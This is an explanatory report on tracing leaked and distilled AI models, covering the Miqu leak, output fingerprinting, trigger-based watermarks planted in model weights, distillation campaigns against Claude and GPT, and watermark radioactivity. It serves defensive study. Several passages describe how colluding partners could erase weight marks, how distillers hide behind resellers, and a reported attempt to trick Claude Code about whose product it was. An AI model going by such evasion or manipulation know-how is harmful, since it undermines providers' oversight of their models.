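When a leaked text has no watermark, a provider can still look for traits typical of its model's writing, called output fingerprints. In January 2024, hobbyists used such traits, along with clues in the files, to work out who had made Miqu, a model that someone had posted online anonymously. When the model itself leaks, as it did here, a mark inside the model is another possible way to trace it.

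### Three days of guessing

Around January 28, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The "70b" meant that the model had 70 billion weights, as many as the largest version of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download.

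The download page for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* offered three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded so that the model could run on cheaper computers. At the usual 16 bits per weight the model would have been about 140 gigabytes, so these versions used only about three to six bits per weight.

The upload itself pointed strongly to Mistral, a Paris AI company. In *miqu 70b*, the notes that came with the files, miqudev told users to write their prompts in Mistral's format. Maxime Labonne, a scientist at JPMorgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "miqu" was short for "MIstral QUantized". But anyone can train Llama 2 to use Mistral's prompt format, and a prankster could have chosen the name.

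The settings in Miqu's files were stronger evidence about its origin. One user noted in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* that theta, a number that affects how the model keeps track of word order, was 1,000,000 in Miqu and 10,000 in ordinary Llama 2 models. Only Code Llama, Meta's programming version of Llama 2, shared the higher value, but Meta didn't release the 70-billion-weight Code Llama until a few days after Miqu appeared. Miqu was therefore probably not an ordinary Llama 2 with light extra training, though the setting didn't show who had changed it.

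Users also compared Miqu's answers with those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its own servers. They asked both models the same questions and had them translate the same passages. Translation is a useful test because a paragraph has many acceptable translations, so close agreement is more surprising than on factual questions, where capable models tend to give the same right answer.

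The comparisons didn't settle what Miqu was. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), an automated digest of that weekend's chat, lists theories that it was a leak of Mistral Medium, a student model trained on Mistral Medium's answers, or a retrained Llama 2. One user examined the weights and concluded that the design was that of Mixtral, another Mistral model. Another dismissed Miqu as fake because it hadn't been released as a torrent, Mistral's usual way of releasing models.

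Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on January 31 in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 so it could start working quickly with a few customers. It finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B in September 2023.

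So the people who thought Miqu came from Mistral and those who thought it was a retrained Llama 2 were both right. Mensch didn't say how Miqu was related to Mistral Medium. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu beat Mistral Medium in some tests, but it could still be either an early version of that model or a separate one.

### Which model it was and who leaked it

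Mensch's post answered two questions, and the public evidence for the two answers is very different.

The evidence that Miqu was Mistral's model is strong. Its settings and answers had already suggested this, and a company has little reason to claim someone else's model, and even less to admit that a customer leaked it. Mensch also proposed an edit to Miqu's Hugging Face page, titled "Might consider attribution".

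The only evidence of the leaker's identity is Mensch's statement. He named neither the customer nor the employee and didn't explain how Mistral had found them. His mention of a watermark suggests that each customer's copy carried its own mark, which Mistral read in the leaked files, but the mark may have been the same in every copy and served only to prove ownership. Delivery records would have been enough to identify the customer if just one had received that version, and the employee may have confessed. With "a few" customers, Mistral needed far less evidence than a provider with 200 partners would. The Miqu leak is therefore a case of successful attribution, but it doesn't show that recipient marks work.

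Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. When a user asked for this in a discussion headed *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload the model again or share it by torrent. The files were still on the site ten months later.

### Four ways to recognise a model

Miqu's users judged resemblance by eye. Researchers have since developed more systematic methods, which need different kinds of access.

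| Method | Access needed | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on text | A sample of text | Five chat models | 97.1% correct, against 20% for guessing |
| Classifier trained on text | A sample of text | Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | 59.8% correct, against 25% for guessing |
| Probing questions (LLMmap) | Eight questions to the running model | 42 model versions | Over 95% correct |
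| Same-model test | Repeated answers from the suspect and from a reference copy | 31 commercial services offering four Llama models | 11 services flagged as different |
| Signature in output probabilities | Probabilities for thousands of possible next tokens | Any model whose final layer the tester knows | One complete set of probabilities is enough |

**Text classifiers** need only the text of an answer, so they are the only one of the four methods that works on a report pasted into a forum, where there is no running model to question. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* describes a classifier trained to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It still did well on prompts unlike those in its training data, and when instructions fixed the length and format of the answers.

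For a restricted model such as Claude Mythos, whose sibling Fable is on general sale, the most important result is the drop to 59.8% for models of one family. Suppose the public web has 10,000 vulnerability reports written by Claude, ten by Mythos and the rest by Fable, and a classifier tells the two apart correctly 97% of the time, which is optimistic. It would flag about 310 reports as Mythos's, and about 300 of those would be Fable's. A report's content may be better evidence than its style, since working attack code that Fable refuses to write probably didn't come from Fable.

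A classifier of this kind also always picks one of the models it was trained to recognize. Given text from a sixth model, it would still name one of the five, so the provider needs to add a "none of these" option and test it on text from a realistic set of other models.

An investigator who can query a suspected model can ask it **probing questions** instead of relying on whatever text happens to leak. LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2024, sends a short fixed list of prompts and uses a trained classifier to identify the model from the replies. Some prompts ask for things that models tend to refuse, because companies train their models to refuse in different words. Others are deliberately garbled. If a website claims to sell cheap access to Mythos, Mythos's provider can buy an account and use this method to check whether the site really has the model or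 is passing off a weaker one.

**Same-model tests** address a narrower question, whether two services run exactly the same model. A simple version works as follows:

1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the suspect service and to a reference copy.
2. A program scores how similar each pair of answers is, for example by counting the characters that match.
3. It compares the similarity of answers from the same service with the similarity of answers from different services. If both run the same model, the two figures should be about equal.
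4. It shuffles the answers between the two services at random many times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

The audit of 31 commercial services cost less than a dollar per service. In trials with about ten answers per prompt, the same test typically caught altered copies about 77% of the time, so a pass is only moderate evidence that two models are identical.

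These tests are sensitive enough to detect quantisation, so a quantised copy like Miqu could fail a comparison with the original even though it is a leak of that model. A leak investigator therefore needs to compare the suspect's distance from the provider's model with its distance from other providers' models. When researchers measured such distances between 13 models, models from the same family were closer to each other than models of the same size from different families.

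**Signatures in output probabilities** come from the arithmetic of a model's last step. Before it chooses a token, the model holds a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h.

Llama 2's largest version has a hidden size d of 8,192 and a vocabulary size V of 32,000, so its 32,000 scores can't take just any combination of values. If d were 2 and V were 3, every possible list of scores would be a point on one plane in three-dimensional space, and a different model's plane would be tilted differently. The softmax step that turns scores into probabilities adds only one dimension, so the logarithms of the model's probabilities always lie in a space of at most 8,193 dimensions out of 32,000. Another model's log probabilities would practically never fall into the same space by accident.

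Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed in 2024 that this signature can identify the source of a single complete output. But the tester needs probabilities for more tokens than the space has dimensions, over 8,000 in this example. Commercial services typically reveal at most about 20, and the text alone contains none. Two versions of a model with the same table W also have the same signature, so it may not distinguish a restricted model from a public version.

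### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

People often ask an unknown model what it is, but a reply such as "I am Claude" is weak evidence of its identity. Models learn from web pages, and since late 2022 many pages have included answers from ChatGPT and Claude, which often begin by naming the model. A model trained on enough of these pages may continue "I am" with the name it has seen most often there. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which could be the result of either ordinary web text or deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers.

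Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a service secretly runs Claude. If Claude would name itself 90% of the time and one in five other models would also call themselves Claude, that answer raises the chance to only 33%. Asking a hundred more times barely helps, because a model that wrongly calls itself Claude will keep doing so. An answer that names a different model is even weaker evidence, since anyone who runs a stolen model can instruct it to use another name.

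Shared training text also weakens style as evidence. Models from different companies have learned some of the same phrases from the same web pages, so a tester should give more weight to odd mistakes than to familiar phrases.

### Why a fingerprint stops at the model

None of these methods can identify which partner a text came from, however accurate they become, because the partners share one model. A longer text doesn't help, since two banks that send the same prompt are equally likely to get each extra word.

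A fingerprint can still shorten the list of suspects when partners have access to different models. OpenAI approves customers for GPT-6 Cyber separately, so a text that clearly came from that model would rule out everyone without that approval. A text from Mythos 5.2 would rule out a partner whose access ended before the model's release in November.

A partner's instructions also leave traces, such as British spelling or a house report template. These may point to a particular bank, but they don't identify the model, and anyone who has seen one of the bank's reports can imitate them.

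### Marking each customer's copy of the weights

A provider that gives out a model's weights, as Mistral did, can mark each recipient's copy. The usual method is to train each copy to give a secret response to a different prompt that nobody would type by accident. If a copy leaks, the provider can identify it by sending the secret prompts to the suspect model and seeing which one works, without needing to inspect its files.

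*CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) did this with three models that write code, the largest with about seven billion weights. The secret prompt is a random string followed by the word "MODELWATERMARK", and each customer's marked copy replies with a different meaningless word, such as "giwhabbfne". There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter replies, so an unmarked model would practically never produce a customer's word by chance.

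The training must preserve the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used fewer than 100 examples per model, including ordinary programming tasks and random strings that should not trigger the reply. They changed only a small share of the weights, choosing ones that mattered to the mark but had little effect on the model's other abilities. All three models then gave the secret replies every time. StarCoder2-7B's performance on one standard coding test did not measurably drop, while simpler ways of adding the same mark clearly reduced it.

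Customers often retrain a model on their own data, which can erase a mark. In StarCoder2-7B, 90% of the marks survived such retraining, compared with none when Zhang and colleagues left out their protective steps. Each copy had ten secret prompts and one working prompt is enough, so this survival rate leaves a comfortable margin.

Training every copy separately still takes work. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, train the mark once and then move it around. They designed the method for groups of organisations that improve a shared model together, with a central server sending each member a fresh copy in every round. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary:

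1. The server trains the embedding of one trigger token until its presence in a prompt makes the model give a preset response.
2. Each member signs a message with its private digital key, and the server uses the signature to pick a different trigger token for that member.
3. Before sending a copy out, the server overwrites that token's embedding with the trained one.
4. When a suspect model turns up, the server tries every member's trigger. The one that works identifies the copy.

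In a seven-billion-weight Llama 2, the change affects 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. Zhao and colleagues report that the check succeeded nearly 100% of the time, that the marks survived further training and quantisation, and that the models typically lost at most 1–2% of their performance. Surviving quantisation matters because leakers shrink models this way to make them usable, as Miqu's leaker did.

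Zhao and colleagues assume that members don't know about the marks and don't collude. The scheme depends heavily on the second assumption, because two members who compared their embedding tables would find that they differ in just two rows, one for each member's trigger. In each row, one of them still has the ordinary numbers, so together they could build a copy with neither mark. This is worse than the film studios' problem, where colluders could blur a well-designed code but not erase it. A provider could use a code like Tardos's here, with one rare token for each position. Even for two colluders among 200 partners, that would take at least several hundred tokens, and altering so many would probably harm the model more than altering one.

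When the weights carry a mark, the accused can also object that the provider made the marked copy and could have leaked it itself. Zhao and colleagues have an outside certification authority take part in the test, which helps show that the test was fair but doesn't show who released the file.

Partners with access to Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber never receive the weights, so marks of this kind can't trace what they leak. But if Anthropic gave each cloud company that offers its models a differently marked copy, the mark would show which company a stolen copy came from. To check the mark, someone would first have to find the stolen model running somewhere that accepts questions. A thief could prevent this by keeping the model on private machines.

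## The distillation campaigns against Claude and GPT, 2024 to 2026

Whoever leaked Miqu copied a finished file, but a company that distills a model has to collect its answers one request at a time, which gives the provider a chance to notice while the copying is under way. The largest known distillation cases involve Chinese companies and American models on general sale. They are the best public record of how a provider works out who is behind thousands of false accounts, although they aren't leaks from a restricted model.

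The accusations became public in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, when OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models".

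### Anthropic's account of February 2026

Eleven days after that memo, Anthropic published far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

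| Company | Exchanges | What the accounts asked for | What pointed to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning tasks, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, understanding of images | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
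| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Request metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the time, the network address and the software that sent it. Anthropic also compared network addresses across accounts, and in some cases other companies reported the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but didn't publish the records or explain which details had matched a researcher or a staff profile.

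If Anthropic read its records correctly, the evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot is strong because it identifies people by name. Someone could frame a rival by entering its name in a software setting, but hardly anyone would keep that up for 3.4 million exchanges. Senior staff are also more likely than junior staff to be acting for the company.

The MiniMax evidence is more mixed. Anthropic noticed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Many heavy users switch on release day, so this is weak evidence of who the user was. A match between the traffic and MiniMax's product plans is more specific evidence. Anthropic caught this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could compare the traffic with those plans in real time.

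DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, but it could still have been useful. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained its own smaller models on about 800,000 answers from R1, so 150,000 well-chosen answers would be a large part of a similar set. Some requests had Claude grade other answers against a scoring guide. A company can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and learns from its scores.

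This evidence shows who asked the questions, but whether the company trained on the answers has to be inferred from what it asked. A lab might also use Claude to write software or to benchmark its own models. US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal work, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary programming. But a company has little use, other than training, for millions of answers concentrated on the skills a model needs to learn.

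In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, adds that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The alleged total averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, or 13 a day over three months, and many legitimate programmers send more.

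### Grouping accounts

With volumes that low, a provider has to look at many accounts together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

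Accounts may share a prompt for innocent reasons, since people copy prompts from tutorials and popular apps send the same instructions for every user. Shared payment methods and accounts that take equal turns are harder to explain this way. Equal turns suggest that a program is spreading one customer's requests so that no account reaches its limit. Anthropic saw this pattern in DeepSeek's traffic.

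Unrelated accounts can share a feature by coincidence, and a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some feature, about 500,000 innocent pairs will share it. Requiring a second, independent match of the same rarity cuts the expected number of innocent pairs to about 0.5. But real features are rarely independent. Students at one university, for example, share a network and may all sign up in the same week of term.

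A poorly designed program can also group accounts through a chain of links. If account A shares a network address with B, and B shares a payment card with C, it will put all three in one group, although A and C have nothing in common. A provider can require each account to match several others in the group, but this misses accounts on the edge of a campaign.

Grouping shows that someone controls a set of accounts but not who it is. To name a company, the provider usually needs the operator to make a mistake, such as signing in to one account from an office network or putting an employee's name on it. The provider then attributes the whole group to that company. If 500 accounts sent 3 million requests and only one led to a lab's employee, attributing all the requests to the lab depends on the evidence linking that account to the other 499. In its published description, Anthropic does not give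 the number of accounts it linked directly to each lab.

### OpenAI's July campaign and its enforcement figures

OpenAI published its own case on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). By July 28, when OpenAI had fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Like some of the campaigns Anthropic described, this one tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which companies withhold partly because rivals can train on it.

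At four prompts per user in two days, the campaign stayed far below any limit on individual accounts, so OpenAI could find it only by recognising what the prompts had in common.

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. That caution was sensible, because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. More than one group could have found the same method, so using it doesn't identify anyone. But OpenAI gave no technical evidence even for the core cluster, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

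In November, OpenAI described its enforcement more generally in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), the company had found several campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a pace that had risen considerably over the summer.

These figures measure effort better than success. A rise may mean more attacks, better detection or a lower threshold for closing accounts. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The number of answers a distiller collects before losing each account would be more informative. OpenAI hasn't published that number, but it averaged about 690 in Anthropic's February cases.

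OpenAI also published no error rate, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) points out. If the company closed 10,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about 1% of them, 100 customers would lose their accounts by mistake. Anthropic reported in October that one set of its filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that figure covers single requests, not decisions to link and close accounts.

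### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government had been making similar accusations since spring. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory (2026) on how Chinese companies copy those models.

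The agencies state that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok from late 2024 onwards, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

They advise providers to watch for three warning signs. The first is a subscription with far more use than its price would suggest, since the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The second is a new account that goes straight to its maximum usage, when an ordinary customer would probably experiment first. The third is traffic on the scale of a large business. All three are easy to measure, but a start-up whose product has just become popular might show every one, so they are better used to choose which accounts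 to investigate than to justify a ban.

The advisory carries more authority than a company's blog post, because the agencies aren't selling a rival product and may have their own intelligence. But for DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list the models each company copied and the skills it wanted without explaining how they know. Some of the dates are also wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025. Both it and GPT-5 came out months after R1, though DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025 and could have used them for a later version. The mistake doesn't undermine the central charge, but it is a reason not to assume that every detail was checked.

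### Altering the answers

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. This has an advantage over closing accounts because a distiller who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for bad training data instead of opening a new account.

According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies found distillers trying to determine whether providers had changed a model's behaviour. A distiller can send the same question through two routes and compare the answers, or run the code in each answer and discard whatever fails. Such changes would therefore work best where a computer can't easily check the answer, as in writing or advice.

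Altering answers harms customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. If it alters answers for 10,000 accounts and 2% of them are innocent, 200 customers get slightly worse answers without knowing it. A customer who loses an account complains, and the provider learns of its mistake, but these customers don't know they have a reason to complain.

The risk is highest with a restricted model, where an altered or planted detail could end up in a patch. With a few hundred known partners, the provider can suspend the account or phone the partner, so it doesn't need to give answers it knows are wrong.

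### Resale and the missing user

A distiller can keep its name out of the provider's records by buying access through someone else. The agencies describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which give customers in China access to American models that the providers don't sell there. According to Anthropic, resellers in this market run large networks of false accounts across its own service and the cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic closes.

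The provider normally identifies a customer from linked records of the payment card, the account and the network the request came from. When someone resells access, those records are accurate but identify the reseller. The customer pays the reseller and connects to the reseller's server, which forwards the request through whichever account is free. Only the reseller can then match a request to a customer, and it may keep no records. The agencies add that some aggregators, legitimate services that offer many companies' models in one place, automatically obscure information about the user.

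One account can also carry the traffic of several customers. Anthropic found a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. If, for example, 5% of that network's traffic came from a lab, an investigator who correctly linked the accounts but attributed all their traffic to the lab would overstate its share twentyfold. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the labs' requests from other customers' in its counts.

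The text of a request can pass through any number of resellers unchanged, because the model needs it to answer. The agencies write that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. An instruction like that probably contains the company's name. File names, internal project titles and employees' names in code comments could also reveal the company. The providers may have identified particular companies behind the proxies this way, though none has confirmed it.

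Since November 20, OpenAI's usage policies have required businesses to get approval before giving outsiders direct access to its models, 日本時事新聞 reports. Companies that only build a model into their own app don't need approval. Transfer stations already broke the rules and won't apply for approval, but OpenAI can now cut off a reseller for lacking it, without having to prove what the reseller's customers did with the answers.

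### Why nobody cites a watermark

None of the accusers appears to have relied on a watermark. For Claude, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic announced its text marking in August 2026, after its accusations in February and June. OpenAI apparently didn't mark text.

Watermarking the outputs wouldn't have helped much. The provider had generated every answer and logged the requests, so it already knew where the text came from, but it didn't know who was behind the accounts. Even a watermark identifying the recipient would have pointed only to the false account or the reseller. A watermark could become useful later if the student model picked up traces of it, but finding them requires testing the student model rather than the traffic.

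### Sharing indicators between companies

Distillers spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Providers can connect the parts by sharing indicators, which are details such as a network address, a payment card or a distinctive prompt that one company has linked to misuse and others can search for. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic also shares indicators with cloud companies and the authorities. The White House plans to share what it knows with AI companies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

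A match at a second company can be good evidence if the two companies worked independently. If Anthropic and OpenAI each traced their own traffic to Moonshot without talking to each other, both would have to be wrong for the accusation to be false. A match adds much less if Anthropic supplied a list of addresses and OpenAI found them in its logs, because that shows the same people used both services but doesn't test whether Anthropic identified them correctly. The companies had been sharing information for months by the time of OpenAI's July case, and neither has said whether its match was independent.

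Shared indicators also go out of date as resellers change addresses, and one company's mistake can spread to the others. A researcher in Singapore who shares a network with a transfer station could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in the same week, with no single company responsible. Sharing the evidence behind each indicator, along with an expiry date, would reduce these risks.

### How far to believe the accusations

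Nobody outside the companies and the government can inspect the evidence. The companies have a fair reason to keep it private, because publishing the clues would show future distillers what to hide. But they could let an independent auditor confirm, without publishing the records, that the evidence supports naming those distillers. None of the accounts so far mentions such an auditor.

The accusers also have something to gain. In its February post, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that holds back its competitors. OpenAI also supports tighter export controls and a law that would let the government sanction foreign distillers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists distillation among the ways Chinese developers try to overcome those controls.

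The companies making these accusations also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well such a company can defend its lead. A company that wanted only to impress investors wouldn't volunteer that a rival had just taken 29 million exchanges from Claude.

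Fortune (2026) presented Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 with authors who accused it of training on pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair and may reduce sympathy for Anthropic, but it is not evidence about whether the accounts belonged to DeepSeek.

Public replies to the accusations have offered little detail. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, but this general denial doesn't address the payment records or staff profiles. CyberScoop asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's account and printed no answer. ASIS International quotes one commentator, Qian, as saying that such beliefs shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

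People at these companies very probably used American models on a large scale, against the providers' rules. Two competing providers and three agencies say so, with many specific details. The exact counts are less certain, and so is how much the answers contributed to the Chinese models. The published evidence falls well short of supporting the agencies' view that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

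### The legal status of a model's answers

Even if a provider could prove that someone had distilled its model, it would be unclear which law the distiller broke. Copyright is a poor fit because a model's answer to an automated prompt probably has no human author, and a US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that copyright requires one.

The obvious alternative is to sue for breach of contract, since the terms forbid using the answers to build a competing model. OpenAI's November policies specifically forbid using its models to write, grade or select training data for a substitute. The ban covers even someone who does this on another's behalf and never trains a model. But if a reseller opened the account, the lab that wanted the answers may never have agreed to any terms.

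A distiller could also argue, as Google did against Genius, that the Copyright Act blocks contract claims that amount to copyright claims. This defence might be available even though the answers are not copyrighted. In a 1997 dispute over basketball scores, the same appeals court that later ruled against Genius held that the Act can block state-law claims even over the uncopyrightable parts of a broadcast. Providers could reply that their claim is different because they object to a competing model, not to the copying of text.

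Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, which may include a model's hidden reasoning but not the answers sold to the public. Laws against hacking might apply to someone who used false accounts to get around a ban, but the Supreme Court narrowed the main US anti-hacking law in 2021. No court appears to have decided such a case, and a US judgment against a company in China would be hard to enforce. This may be why the US companies have taken their complaints to Congress.

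### When the distiller is a vetted partner

A partner has far fewer accounts to spread its requests across, and the provider knows who uses them. Anthropic's top tier allows 25 users, each of whom would have to send about 1,500 requests a day for 90 days to collect as many answers as Moonshot did. That volume would stand out in most organisations, though perhaps not in one that runs agents overnight.

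A smaller campaign wouldn't stand out by volume. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, spread across 25 users over the same period, would be 67 a day each, so the provider would have to look at what the users asked. A bank given access to Mythos to check its own software has no reason to request 10,000 practice tasks or to have answers graded against a scoring guide. A security firm that trains its own tools might have a reason to, so its access agreement should specify whether it may train on Mythos's answers.

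Records of ordinary defensive work may also be good training material. OpenAI had one of its strongest models do programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of a weaker model on the records. One copy got the full reasoning and the other only the summaries that users see. 日本時事新聞 gives the results after some further training. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws, the copy with full reasoning scored 36.0% and the copy with summaries 26.2% when both could reason at length. When both had to reason much more briefly, the copy with summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. The published figures don't include the weaker model's score before training, so they don't show how much the summaries taught it. OpenAI still concluded that full records of authorised work, in bulk, teach skills that go beyond the original tasks. A partner could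 therefore build a useful training set without sending a suspicious request.

Most distillers have little reason to use a partner's account. Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot copied, shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5, and anyone in a supported country can buy it. A partner's account is useful mainly for the hacking work that Fable refuses to do, and someone who wants that can also apply for approval under a false identity. Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up accounts among the routes that people most often abused to set up fraudulent accounts, and has since tightened its checks on all three.

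Resale can also happen through a partner's own products. When a security firm builds Mythos into a service, its customers' requests reach Anthropic through the firm's account, as a transfer station's do, except that the firm has permission. Anthropic can require the firm to label every request with a coded customer number. It could then see if one customer among 1,000 was sending most of the unusual prompts, and ask the firm for that customer's name without learning the others'.

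A signed contract also removes some of the legal doubt, because the partner can't claim it never agreed to the terms. The contract can give the provider a right to inspect the training data of any model the partner builds while it has access. That would settle whether the partner trained on the answers, which outsiders have had to infer in every case so far.

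## Testing whether another model was trained on marked text

A provider with no right to inspect a company's training data can still query the model trained on it. If the provider's answers carried a watermark, a model trained on enough of them will show a faint trace of the watermark in its own outputs.

### How a student picks up the mark

The green-list watermark described earlier favours a different set of words after each stretch of text. Suppose that after "the server" the key makes "replies" green and "responds" red, and that the unmarked teacher would use each word half the time. At a fairly strong setting (δ = 3), the marked teacher writes "replies" 95% of the time. Training pushes the student to predict the teacher's text, so the student also comes to prefer "replies" after "the server". It picks up thousands of small preferences like this, which look like ordinary habits of style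 to anyone without the key.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, measured how well a provider can find these preferences. They had a Llama 2 model write about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, with different shares watermarked, and trained the older Llama 1 on each mixture.

The ordinary watermark test hardly works on a student model trained on marked text, because the student has learned a preference only after word pairs it saw in that text, and most pairs in its own writing are not among them. Sander and colleagues therefore looked only where a trace was likely. When they had the student's weights, they fed it marked text and checked which word it predicted next at each point. When they could only query the student, they gave it the teacher's instructions and scored only the words that followed pairs the teacher had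 used.

The results depend on what the provider can see. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the student model had never been trained on marked text.

| Access to the student | Provider has the text the student learned from | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
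| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | No | At least 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The results in all four rows would meet the 1-in-20,000 standard for 200 partners. The first two rows need usage logs, which can include a lot of text that the distiller never used. With the student's weights and a 5% marked share, the p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰ when only a tenth of the logged text had been used in training. A student may take months to appear, and the logs are usually gone by then, so one of the last two rows will often apply.

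Without logs, the provider has to generate new marked text similar to what it thinks the student learned from. A wrong guess weakens the evidence. For a student trained on marked English text, English prompts gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, but prompts in other languages gave values between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻².

The test can also lead a provider to falsely accuse a company whose model was never trained on marked text. If the prompt contains marked text and the student repeats some of it, the answer looks marked. Sander and colleagues found that a student with no marked training text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for this reason. When they stopped scoring any word whose two preceding words already appeared as a pair in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

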